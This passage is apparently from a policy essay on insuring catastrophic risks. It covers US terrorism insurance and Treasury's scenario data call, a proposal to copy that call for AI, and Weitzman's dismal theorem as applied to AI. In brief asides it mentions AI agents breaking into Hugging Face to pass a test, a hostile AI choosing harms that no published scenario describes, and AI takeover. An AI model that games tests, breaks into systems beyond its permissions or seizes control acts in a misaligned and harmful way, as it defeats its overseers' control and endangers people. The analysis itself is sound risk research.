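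Laboratory trials give better evidence but take longer still. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, participants gained access to two newly released models, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. The volunteers put questions to chatbots, whereas by July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) was reporting evaluations in which AI agents could already choose and operate some specialised biological tools themselves. The industry group warned that such agents may reduce the expertise a person needs, which the 2025 trial was not designed to measure.

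## Terrorism and the insurers' annual scenario exercise

Like an AI-assisted epidemic, terrorism has no natural frequency, because it depends on what people decide to do. Before September 2001, American commercial policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $59bn in 2024 dollars, of which reinsurers paid about two thirds. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, and many people thought it uninsurable.

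The withdrawal also threatened property lending, because lenders often want a building insured before they finance it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* describes it as a temporary programme, due to end in 2005, that would give insurers time to gather data and build capacity.

### Who pays after an attack

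The Act requires insurers that sell certain kinds of commercial cover, including property, liability and workers' compensation, to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. Insurers set the price within state rules, and customers may decline. In exchange, the federal government shares the largest losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the current terms.

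Suppose an insurer collected $1bn of premiums in these lines last year and an attack costs it $1.2bn. The government shares the loss only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry pass $200m for the year. The insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of last year's premiums, or $200m. The government then pays 80% of the remaining $1bn and the insurer 20%, so the insurer pays a total of $400m and the government $800m. Once the year's insured losses reach $100bn, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays more, and victims bear the rest.

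If the industry's own payments come to less than a yearly threshold, $58.7bn in 2026, Treasury must recover 140% of the government's share, or $1.12bn in this example. It adds a surcharge to every commercial policy in the covered lines, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. After a larger disaster, Treasury can decide how much to recover.

Because the deductibles rise with premiums, the private share of losses has grown. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* puts insurers' combined deductibles at about $63bn in 2024, slightly more than the insured losses of 11 September in 2025 dollars. If another attack the size of 11 September hit insurers in proportion to their premiums, the government would pay nothing. A real attack would hit some insurers much harder than others, so federal payments would begin when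 total insured losses were well below $63bn.

Congress has extended the programme four times, and it now expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it through 2034, Carrier Management reported. A matching Senate bill has 31 cosponsors, and four senators have offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to APPA, which represents publicly owned electricity companies.

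### The yearly data call

Each year Treasury also runs a data call, which has been mandatory since 2017. Insurers report their premiums, policies and reinsurance. Larger insurers must also estimate what one hypothetical attack would cost them.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy the exercise for AI. They describe the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over a group of data centres in Virginia, destroying several. At about the same time, others use malware to attack a large cloud provider, which restores service within 168 hours. Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it damages. Each insurer then calculates its losses and how much of them it, its reinsurers and the government would each pay.

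Nearly all the large insurers answer. Carpenter and colleagues put the response rate at 90% or more. The U.S. Treasury estimates that the larger American insurers that replied in 2026 wrote at least 99.7% of that group's premiums. The figure for small insurers was 74.1%, down from 86.4% a year earlier, but Treasury does not ask them the scenario question.

The totals below come from adding up the results for each group of insurers in Treasury's 2024 and 2026 reports. A captive is an insurer that a company sets up to cover its own risks.

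| Data call | Place | Insured loss | Federal payments | Captives' share of federal payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3bn | $1.5bn | 91% |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1bn | $4.5bn | 96% |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5bn | $0.3bn | 98% |
| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6bn | $4.8bn | 46% |

Captives collect only about 5% of the premiums in the covered lines, so their deductibles are small, and one large claim from their owner can exceed them. In the first three scenarios, the larger ordinary insurers would have received nothing from the government because their losses stayed within their deductibles.

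The Ashburn scenario was the first of the four to break that pattern. Insurers attributed about $12.9bn of its cost to the cloud attack and only $1.6bn to property damage and injured workers. The shared cloud provider spread cyber losses to insurers of every kind, which a bomb in one city had not done. The larger insurers would have received $1.1bn.

For its 2024 report, Treasury also used commercial models to estimate the effects of a terrorist attack on nuclear power plants. With a large release of radioactive material, estimated total losses exceeded $240bn, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Even if insurance covered all of that, the programme's $100bn cap would leave $140bn unpaid.

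### One loss without a frequency

The data call covers only part of what a catastrophe model does. Treasury specifies the attack and how much it destroys, which replaces the hazard module and part of the vulnerability module. Insurers look up their policies and apply the terms. Neither Treasury nor the insurers estimate how often such an attack would occur.

The exercise produces a single loss without a probability, so the loss could fall anywhere on an exceedance-probability curve. If the Ashburn attack has a 2% chance each year, it adds $292m to the industry's average annual loss. At one chance in 500 it adds $29m, and at one in 5,000 it adds $2.9m. The insurers' answers are the same in all three cases. Running a hundred scenarios would not supply the probability either, because scenario writers choose them for interest and severity, and the share that exceed $10bn does not show how often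 real attacks would.

The U.S. Treasury used a cyber catastrophe model to simulate a ransomware worm spreading through a common operating system and estimate a loss curve for the policies of 61 insurers. The average annual loss was $239m, with no loss at the 50-year return period, $3.3bn at 100 years and $49.2bn at 1,000 years. Only about ten of the 10,000 simulations reach or exceed the 1,000-year loss, and the frequencies come from the model's own assumptions. But the curve at least lets Treasury compare these losses with a premium.

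Nuclear engineers also once had accident scenarios without good estimates of how often they would happen. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission examined three accidents at a reactor about 30 miles from a major city and estimated property damage at $500,000 to about $7bn. The first probabilistic study of core meltdowns followed in 1975. According to the U.S. Treasury, that study found accidents more likely than people had believed but less harmful outside the plant. Regulators later required such analysis at every plant, but the outside threats they listed included earthquakes and windstorms, not terrorism.

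A scenario without a probability can still show whether an insurer would survive. Suppose an insurer has $1bn of capital, collects $2bn a year in covered premiums and would lose $3bn in the scenario. Under the federal programme, it would pay a $400m deductible and 20% of the remaining loss, or $520m. The total of $920m would leave it barely solvent. Without the programme, the loss would be three times its capital. A regulator would still need some idea of the attack's probability to decide how much capital to demand.

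In its form for larger insurers, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), the U.S. Treasury already asks for their capital as well as their premiums. The company that collects the answers aggregates or anonymises them before passing them on, and Treasury publishes results only for broad groups. The published tables therefore show where the federal backstop would start but not which insurers would fail.

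### A data call for AI

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the government write detailed AI disaster scenarios each year and require insurers to estimate the losses. They argue that the scenarios would help officials find countermeasures even if the loss estimates were poor. Existing AI war games do not produce systematic loss estimates. Insurers have the staff to make them and routinely do so with their own money at stake.

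Lloyd's of London has run disaster scenarios for decades, but 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with the more than 700 insurers expected in the Treasury's 2017 exercise. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that running the whole terrorism programme costs $4m to $7m a year. If an AI exercise cost a similar amount, it would not have to achieve much to be worthwhile.

The most useful result of an AI version of the exercise might be a record of who depends on which model. On the terrorism form, each insurer must list the postcodes where it has the most property at risk. An AI form could ask for the five AI models an insurer's customers depend on most. Few insurers could answer today, but a compulsory question would give them a reason to find out.

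The losses would be harder to estimate than those of a plane crash. Treasury considers liability claims too difficult to predict and has asked about them only in 2020. After a faulty model update, most of the insured cost could be liability claims. The covered lines also exclude life and health insurance. In a scenario where an epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the present form would record little beyond claims for infected workers and interrupted business.

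Writing the scenario also means fixing some of the largest uncertainties by assumption. The 2026 exercise assumed a cloud outage of no more than a week. For a faulty AI model, Treasury would have to specify how many months passed before anyone noticed the fault, and that number may affect the cost more than anything an insurer knows.

Copying the data call would not extend the federal backstop to AI. An attack counts as terrorism under the Act only if the attackers meant to coerce the public or influence the government. That excludes faulty updates and incidents like the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test. GAO, Congress's audit office, says even deliberate cyberattacks are hard to certify as terrorism, partly because they may not be violent or dangerous enough. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) wants a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses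 because it expects terrorism to account for only a fraction of them.

### The model behind the proposal

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes the formal case for combining scenarios with underwriting. It sorts disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. In its method, one team writes a detailed story, which moves a disaster from the third group to the second. A separate team of underwriters then estimates the disaster's probability and cost. The organisers add these estimates to those for disasters that have happened, publish the result and start again.

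The underwriters in this procedure supply the probability that the Treasury exercise leaves out. With it, the expected yearly loss from each kind of disaster is

λ × ξ

where λ is the number of events a year and ξ the average loss per event. An analyst who writes no scenarios still has some chance, π, of noticing an imagined risk. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

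An event that happens on average once in 200 years and causes an average loss of $40bn adds $200m a year to expected losses. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing it will on average leave out $150m of that, and will also underestimate how widely losses can vary. Writing scenarios helps most at the beginning, and helps less if other analysts learn to spot the same dangers.

This result is nearly true by definition. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the scenario team's estimate, so anyone who leaves out a positive number will come out too low. The proof does not show that the scenario team's number is right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by the underwriters, but their main model assumes that these average out to zero. That assumption fails if experts err in the same direction, as the virologists did when they forecast the laboratory trial.

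The model also requires a finite average loss, which rules out an unbounded loss with a tail index of 1 or below. The result about variation requires a finite variance, which for a power law means an index above 2. The curves of two of the three cyber vendors implied an index below 2.

Disasters in the model occur independently and at a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. They say their central conclusion still holds if disasters are correlated. That is right for the average loss, but capital and premiums depend on how many losses occur together, as in the example of the 6,000 firms that shared one AI model.

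*Dark Speculation* also considers the opposite error, in which an alarming story inflates the estimate and regulators needlessly stop a useful technology. It proposes separating the writers from the underwriters, so that underwriters can give a far-fetched story a very low probability. In the 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues likewise argue that underwriting would calm excessive fears about AI. The present data call cannot do this, because it does not collect probabilities from underwriters. If Treasury copied it unchanged, it would publish a large loss from an implausible disaster in the same form as one from a plausible disaster. An AI version would need at least a question about probability, and the answers could vary as widely as the epidemic forecasters' did.

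An AI system with harmful goals might read the published scenarios and choose a kind of harm that nobody had described, a problem that terrorism shares only in part. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though that would make it harder to pool what people learn.

### Disasters that spread

The 2026 essay considers the objection that AI disasters could be far larger than anything in a data call. They might be global, and one failure might set off others. An exercise large enough to cover such disasters might look very different from the Treasury's.

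Carpenter and colleagues give three replies. First, estimates for one disaster can inform estimates for similar ones, and an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would cause kinds of damage that insurers already study. Second, nobody can know whether the exercise would work without trying it, and people were equally pessimistic about terrorism in 2001. Third, any AI policy would have to grow along with the technology, so the need to scale up is not a flaw specific to this one.

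The reply about similar disasters is convincing for separate events. A power cut costs a factory much the same whether an AI system or a storm caused it. The reply is weaker for a cascade, where the total loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. Repairs to the factory take longer if the cloud provider, the port and the bank have failed too. Ashburn combined two attacks, but insurers could treat them as nearly separate losses because Treasury assumed that the cloud service would return within a week. A scenario writer could drop that assumption, but in a severe enough cascade the insurers, reinsurers and courts that settle claims would fail too, and an insurer's estimate of its own payments would mean little.

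### Priced, or only shared?

The comparison with 2001 depends on insurers having since learned to price terrorism. They do charge for it, and the U.S. Treasury estimates that insurers other than captives earned about $64.1bn in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the covered lines. The federal programme has never paid a claim, according to Congressman Mike Flood's office (*House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026).

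Those premiums, which average $2.8bn a year, are not enough to work out how large insurers think the risk is. If all of the money went towards claims, it would pay for an attack as costly as 11 September about every 21 years. If only a quarter did, as with hurricane cover in the Florida Keys, it would pay for one about every 85 years. Both figures ignore smaller attacks and the federal share, and both are compatible with 23 years without a federal payment.

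Insurers base workers' compensation charges for terrorism partly on catastrophe models, and the people who set the rates also take the federal backstop into account. State law forbids workers' compensation insurers to exclude terrorism and sets no limit on what they may owe. The broker Aon told Treasury that without the backstop, these insurers could reduce their risk only by no longer selling the cover.

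There is some evidence that private capacity has grown. The industry-wide loss needed to trigger federal payments rose from $50m in 2006 to $200m in 2020, and higher premiums have raised insurers' deductibles, yet cover has remained widely available and cheap. But federal law reduces the loss that insurers have to price, much as a policy limit does. Commercial policyholders repay most or all of the government's share afterwards, and victims bear any losses above $100bn, which nobody has to price in advance.

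A policy sold in 2027 that runs into 2028 could give better evidence. If Congress has not extended the programme when the policy is sold, the insurer will have to price some months of terrorism cover without a backstop, exclude terrorism for those months or refuse the business. An extension before the sale would remove the test.

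## Climate change and Weitzman's dismal theorem

The American terrorism insurance programme stops paying once insured losses in a year reach $100bn. A government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing larger disasters, and premiums are little help because insurers charge only for what they might have to pay. Economists have argued about this question mostly in connection with climate change.

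The argument depends on a result that the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considered people who dislike risk and have to work out from limited data how bad the future could get. The amount worth paying to make the future safer may then have no finite limit.

The practical worry was how far the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. In 2007 the UN's climate panel gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman averaged the upper estimates from 22 studies and added the warming that thawing permafrost might cause by releasing methane. He arrived at a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries. He called these probabilities "wildly uncertain". An earlier version of the paper,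 *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007), had used a 2% chance of more than 8°C.

### The price of a sure dollar

Weitzman measured the cost of an uncertain future by asking what people would pay today for one guaranteed extra dollar of consumption about two centuries from now. The more likely people are to be desperately poor by then, the more that dollar is worth.

Economists often describe the satisfaction, or utility, that people get from consumption with the formula

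U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where C is consumption as a multiple of today's level and η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The extra satisfaction from one more dollar is then C^(−η). Weitzman took η to be about 2. At that value, a person with half of today's consumption gets four times as much from an extra dollar as someone with all of it, and a person with a tenth gets 100 times as much.

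The price of a sure future dollar is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, multiplied by a factor for impatience, which the examples below leave out. Suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption doubles and a 1% chance that it falls to a tenth. The price is

0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 100 = $1.25

The 1% chance of disaster accounts for $1 of this. A disaster that left people ten times poorer still would count 100 times as much, so it would have to be 100 times rarer to add the same amount.

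Weitzman worked with the logarithm of consumption, Y = ln C. Since C = exp(Y), the price of a sure dollar is the average of exp(−ηY). If Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s, a standard formula gives that average:

price = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

Growth of 1% a year for 200 years makes people about 7.4 times richer, which corresponds to μ = 2. Let s = 1, so that consumption could easily be 2.7 times higher or lower than expected. With η = 2, the price is exp(−4 + 2), or $0.135. People expect to be much richer, so they would pay little for an extra dollar.

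### Learning the spread from ten observations

That formula assumes that everyone knows s, the spread of possible outcomes. In practice people have to estimate it, and Weitzman treated each scientific or economic study as one observation. Suppose ten observations suggest a spread of 1. The true spread could still be larger, and the price rises extremely fast with it. The probabilities below start from a standard assumption that favours no particular scale before the data come in:

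| Spread, s | Chance that the true spread is at least this large | Price of a sure dollar at this spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | $0.135 |
| 2 | 0.9% | $55 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,600 | $1.2m |
| 5 | 1 in 440,000 | about $10²⁰ |

As the spread s increases, its chance shrinks like a power of s, while the price grows like the exponential of s². The price grows faster than the chance shrinks, so the average price over all possible spreads is infinite. A thousand observations would make large spreads much rarer, but their chance would still shrink only like a power of s, so the average would still be infinite.

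Averaging bell curves of different widths produces a Student-t distribution. It looks almost the same as a normal distribution near the middle but has a fat tail. The next table compares the two, using ten observations and the same mean and spread as before:

| Standard deviations below the mean | Consumption compared with today | Chance of falling this low, normal | Chance, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
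| 2 | the same | 1 in 44 | 1 in 27 |
| 4 | 14% | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 790 |
| 6 | 2% | 1 in 1bn | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.03% | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 1.3m |

The fat tail comes entirely from not knowing which bell curve is correct, since each curve on its own has a thin tail.

### A floor under consumption

Nobody can act on an infinite price, so Weitzman put a floor, D, under consumption and treated anything below it as death. The floor depends on the value of a statistical life. With η = 2 the algebra is short. Set the satisfaction of being dead at zero, so that the satisfaction of being alive is

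U = 1/D − 1/C

At today's consumption, C = 1, this equals 1/D − 1. A person who accepts a small extra risk q of dying loses q × (1/D − 1) on average, and needs that much extra consumption to make up for it. The value of a life, measured in multiples of consumption and written λ, is therefore 1/D − 1, and the floor is

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

Studies of how people trade money for safety put λ at very roughly 100, so the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman argued that the value of a whole civilisation should be much higher, perhaps 1,000 times consumption or more. The floor then drops, and the price of a sure dollar in the ten-observation example rises:

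| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Price, normal | Price, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | $0.135 | about $0.35 |
| 100 | about 1% | $0.135 | about $1.10 |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | $0.135 | about $5.40 |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% | $0.135 | about $51 |
| No limit | none | $0.135 | infinite |

The dismal theorem is about the last column. However many observations people have, the price rises without limit as λ rises. For any fixed λ, enough data will bring the price back to its true value, but no amount of data is enough for every λ. The choice of floor makes no practical difference with a normal distribution, but with a Student-t the price depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

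The floor also matters for simulations. Weitzman argued that a climate model must include outcomes in which people lose 99% or more of their consumption before the modeller can safely ignore the rest. Most simulated futures would contain no such disaster, so he recommended sampling the worst ones more often.

### What a society would pay and what an insurer would charge

The theorem concerns what a risk-averse society would pay to avoid a disaster, whereas an insurer's premium depends on how much money it expects to pay out. One of Weitzman's examples shows how much the two amounts can differ. It assumes a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and sets λ, people's satisfaction at their current consumption, to 1,000. If extinction counts as zero, average satisfaction is 99.5% of 1,000, or 995. If people paid to remove the risk and kept a share C of their consumption, their satisfaction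 would be 1,001 − 1/C. The two are equal when C is one sixth, so people would give up as much as 83% of their consumption. With λ at 100, they would give up 33%.

For a person who consumes $60,000 a year, those shares come to $50,000 and $20,000. The expected money loss is 0.5% of $60,000, or $300. An insurer using the same multiple of expected loss as for hurricanes in the Florida Keys would charge about $1,200. If the policy had a $12,000 limit, the expected payout would be only $60.

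The infinity in Weitzman's model comes from the value of a dollar to people who have almost nothing. The money loss is finite, because a society can't lose more than everything it consumes. The infinite averages in some cyber data come instead from the size of the money losses.

Fat tails therefore do not always lead to a dismal result. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) report that a normal curve fitted to American hurricane damage implies that 1% of storms cause more than $31.1bn in damage. Three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 did so, and the tail is so fat that the variance is infinite. The average is still finite, so insurers can calculate a premium. Society's willingness to pay is also finite, because even the worst storm destroys only a small part of a country's consumption and leaves the value of an extra dollar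 nearly unchanged for most people.

An unlimited policy covering court awards with a tail index below 1 would have no finite premium. Society's expected loss would still be finite, and much smaller than the insurer's, because an award mostly moves money from one party to another. For climate catastrophe, by contrast, a policy with a limit can have a modest premium while society would pay a huge sum for prevention.

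What people will pay for insurance can also be more or less than what insurers must charge. Conte and Kelly describe simulations by Carolyn Kousky and Roger Cooke in which natural disasters with fat-tailed, correlated damage force insurers to charge more than homeowners will pay for full cover, which explains why some houses stay uninsured. In Weitzman's example, people would pay far more than an insurer would charge, but insurance would not prevent the catastrophe, which is what they want.

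### Nordhaus and the killer asteroid

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the most widely used climate models, objected mainly to the assumption that the satisfaction from extra consumption grows without bound as consumption nears zero. The theorem fails without this assumption. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) imagines an asteroid that could destroy the Earth and that engineers could deflect for $10tn. Under Weitzman's utility formula without a floor, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10²⁰ or far smaller. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus concluded that the formula cannot describe what people want.

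Nordhaus also looked for evidence that consumption collapses in the way the theorem requires. He used a simpler model in which the chance of consumption falling below a share c of its normal level shrinks like c^a. The price of a sure dollar is then infinite only if η is at least a. Under Weitzman's Student-t distribution, that chance shrinks more slowly than any positive power of c, so the price is infinite for every positive η.

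Nordhaus fitted the power law to output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of ten-year periods, often because of war or a collapse in commodity prices. Estimates of a ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on how severe a decline had to be to count. Taking 3 as typical, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the price to be infinite, which is higher than people normally show.

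That threshold appears to be one too high. The estimated exponent comes from cumulative probabilities, so the threshold is the exponent itself. Nordhaus added 1, which would be right if the exponent described the probability density. Without the added 1, the threshold for the worst disasters is about 2.3, and the margin of error includes Weitzman's value of 2. The evidence still does not show that the price is infinite, but it is less reassuring than Nordhaus claimed. Each of these disasters also struck a single country, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

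Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman's temperature estimates, which averaged the top 5% figure from each of 22 studies. That method is correct only if all the studies use the same data. When studies have some independent evidence, combining them should narrow the range, and averaging their extremes loses that information. It would be easy to make the same mistake with surveys of AI experts, though experts who read the same few papers may have little independent evidence to combine.

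### Pindyck and Costello on limits

Robert Pindyck (2011) asked what happens if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, however poor people become. Fat tails then lose their special importance, and a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending or more. For example, one hypothetical risk has a 5% chance of cutting consumption to a tenth and no chance of anything worse. Another is usually milder but has a fatter tail, with a 1% chance of a fall to a tenth, a 0.1% chance of a fall to a hundredth and a 0.01% chance of a fall to a thousandth.

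| Contribution to the price of a sure dollar, η = 2 | No limit on the value of a dollar | Limit of 100 times today's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a fall to a tenth | $5 | $5 |
| Fatter tail | $111 | $1.11 |

With the limit in place, the extreme outcomes count no more than a fall to a tenth, and they are much rarer, so the moderate disaster deserves more money. Conte and Kelly point out that the answer still depends on where the limit is set.

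Christopher Costello and colleagues (2010) put the limit on temperature, because the Earth receives a finite amount of energy from the sun and so cannot keep warming for ever. In their model, people would give up 3% to 5% of consumption to avoid all climate damage, and it made little difference whether the limit was 20°C or 50°C of warming. The result depends on their assumption that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of output. Weitzman thought that warming of 10°C to 20°C might destroy civilisation, in which case limiting temperature in the model would not limit the harm.

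Conte and Kelly report work by Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault that sets a floor on how little people could consume in the worst case. With a floor of 0.5% of today's consumption, people would give up 10% of consumption each year to prevent warming. With a floor of one ten-millionth of today's consumption, they would give up 99%. Conte and Kelly take this as evidence that spending is sensitive only to very low floors, which is fair for most purposes. But a society that thinks extinction is possible has reason to care about those floors.

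### Saving for the worst case

Larry Karp, and separately John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, argued that an infinite price for one sure dollar is a poor guide to how much to spend in total. Suppose people could store consumption with certainty that it would survive. Once they had stored 10% of today's consumption, nobody could fall below that level, and with η = 2 a further dollar would be worth at most 100 times what a dollar is worth today. Storing more than half would never make sense, because storing half would already make the future at least as rich as the present.

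Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepted the mathematics but doubted that any such store exists, because cutting emissions changes the odds of catastrophe without guaranteeing anything to anyone. Millner therefore modelled spending as a way to thin the tail. It is then worth spending at least enough to make the tail thin enough for the total to be finite. If no amount of spending can do that, total willingness to pay is also unlimited. Using Nordhaus's own formula for climate damage and a fat-tailed estimate of warming, Millner found that any η above 1.5 would justify keeping carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. With Weitzman's steeper damage formula, an η above 1.15 would be enough.

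Millner similarly repaired the theorem to answer the objection that temperature has a limit. There probably is a physical limit to warming by any given date, because the oceans take longer to heat when the final temperature is higher. But that limit rises with time, and a finite temperature can still be fatal. The damage formulas that Costello and colleagues used, like most in climate economics, leave people with some consumption even at temperatures that would boil blood.

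The assumption about what people believe before they see any data is another weak point. Millner noted that a different standard rule for setting these beliefs makes the probability of a large spread s fall exponentially rather than as a power of s, and suggested that this would remove the fat tail. The rule does make the tail thinner, but the price in the example above would still be infinite, because it grows like the exponential of s², which is too fast for an exponential decline in s to offset. The price would be finite only if people were confident in advance that very large spreads are almost impossible.

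### The objection that survives

Millner concluded that objections to the theorem's policy relevance and its fat tails do not refute it, because economists can extend the theorem to answer both. But the objection to its utility function holds, because if an extra dollar has a finite value even to someone with nothing, the price of a sure dollar is finite however fat the tail is.

As a replacement, Millner proposed adding a constant, ν, to consumption before calculating utility, as if people always had at least that much to live on. With a very fat-tailed distribution, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cut the price of a guaranteed dollar by a factor of about 100 million. Increases above 1 made little difference, so Millner suggested that values in that range would let economists ignore the extreme tail.

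That range implies only a mild aversion to extreme poverty. In Millner's calculation, with η at 4, setting ν to 1 is equivalent to giving everyone a cushion of four times today's consumption. An extra dollar is then only about 2.4 times as valuable to a person with nothing as to a person at today's level, which is implausible for anyone close to starvation. Smaller values of ν describe desperate poverty better, but they make the price depend heavily on the choice of ν again. Conte and Kelly add that published estimates of the constant range from negative to far above 1.

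Even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, the loss to society as a whole might be unlimited. Millner gives an example in which people differ in how risk-averse they are. The sum of their utilities can still fall without limit, because the most risk-averse people dominate it even if they are a tiny minority. This happens only if there is no limit to how risk-averse people can be, but it means that a survey of ordinary households could miss the people whose preferences most affect the total.

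Millner also criticised the models used by Weitzman and most of his critics for averaging over whoever is alive. This treats a world of near-zero consumption as if its population had not changed, when most people would have died. If a welfare measure counts the number of survivors and population falls quickly enough as consumption falls, extreme poverty has less effect on the total because few people remain to suffer it. Millner called for an explicit ethical choice about how to value lives that never happen.

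### Weitzman's replies

Weitzman had expected some of these objections in 2009. An economist can easily remove the infinity by capping the losses, cutting off the tail or changing the utility function. But the result is a large finite number that depends on the cap, and nobody has good evidence for where to set the cap. The table of floors shows the same difficulty, with the price rising from about $1 to about $51 as the floor drops from 1% to 0.01%.

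In 2011 Weitzman compared the dispute to advice about fire insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner that a policy against total loss is unnecessary because houses like this one rarely burn down, and another says it is essential. Even if both seem equally credible, the homeowner should not toss a coin. Rendall's draft paper *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017) adds numbers to the comparison. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the fire risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Then $500,000 of cover is worth about $230 a year, so a $200 policy is a good purchase even though the reassuring adviser is probably right.

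Rendall also shows why it matters that the loss is finite. If a catastrophe were infinitely bad, any action with the slightest chance of causing it would have an infinite expected loss. Burning more coal might cause runaway warming, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression and then a nuclear war. Both policies would then have an infinite expected loss, so the theory could not rank them. If the loss is enormous but finite, the probabilities matter again, and burning more coal is clearly more dangerous.

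Weitzman later gave up the infinite result. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013) reduces the model to two possible futures, one normal and one catastrophic. As the catastrophe becomes worse and rarer along a fat tail, the value of removing one tonne of carbon dioxide grows without limit. Weitzman called this "an absurd result" and the limit "empirically unbelievable", since no society would pay an infinite amount to remove a tonne of gas. The tail might be thinner than the model assumes, the utility formula might not apply to extreme poverty, or the worst outcomes might be so far in the future that discounting shrinks them. Weitzman considered Millner's assessment of the objections fair.

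Weitzman still held that economists must look at the tail, and called the theorem a "cautionary tale". Economists can safely ignore losses beyond some rare level, as a regulator does by looking only at the 100-year figure, when the tail is thin, but with a fat tail the answer depends on where the analysis stops.

Conte and Kelly found nothing in their survey that contradicts Weitzman's view of the climate tail, but they knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated probabilities in that tail fall as a power law or faster. Learning about the climate may help more than the theorem suggests. In a model by David Kelly and Zhuo Tan that they describe, a few decades of temperature records narrow the uncertainty enough for governments to correct their policy in time.

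They also explain why the theorem's infinite result may matter less than the dispute implies. In Nordhaus's model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output. If a model with sensible limits implies that people should pay at least that much to avoid the risk, it leads to the same policy as the dismal theorem, which is zero emissions. The useful comparison is between a finite willingness to pay and the cost of the precaution.

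### Which premises carry over to AI

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned AI in passing, but neither analyzed it. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of about half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus ended with a reference to "robotic enslavement".

The premise about learning applies easily to AI. Weitzman worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck, while greenhouse gases are an experiment that nobody has run before. AI is more like greenhouse gases in this respect. Climate scientists have ice cores that go back 400,000 years, but forecasters of AI-assisted epidemics have no past cases. Assuming ten observations, as in the example above, would be generous for AI.

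The mathematical form of the premise is less secure. Weitzman assumed that consumption growth follows a distribution with one unknown spread, and Millner found no good argument for that even in the climate case. For AI, the spread would have to describe large gains as well as losses. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster economic growth against existential risk, and a single bell curve of unknown spread would be a crude way to describe both possibilities.

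The premise of unlimited consumption loss is open to dispute. No physical limit caps the harm from AI as finite sunlight caps warming, and a hostile AI system might cut off any consumption people had set aside. But Weitzman's infinity comes from survivors who grow poorer without end. Extinction leaves no survivors, and his model treats it as falling through the floor, a finite loss set by λ. The theorem therefore fits a future where people live in misery under AI control better than one where AI kills everyone.

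Discounting reduces the expected loss less for AI than for climate change. Weitzman allowed that the worst warming might arrive so late that its present value is small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reports that many experts place catastrophic AI risks within the next decade. A short period also leaves less time for the gradual learning that Conte and Kelly describe. Millner's condition about policy applies too, since the case for spending depends on whether it thins the tail of the loss distribution. Spending may thin it for AI-assisted epidemics, since the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk.

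Economists have found that spending a lot on AI safety can be justified even if the amount worth spending is finite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would pay a large amount to avoid human extinction or another catastrophe after an AI takeover, even when the probability is low. Jones starts from the finite value that American policymakers place on a life and concludes that even a 1% risk could justify very large spending.

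## Liability caps for nuclear power, space launches and AI

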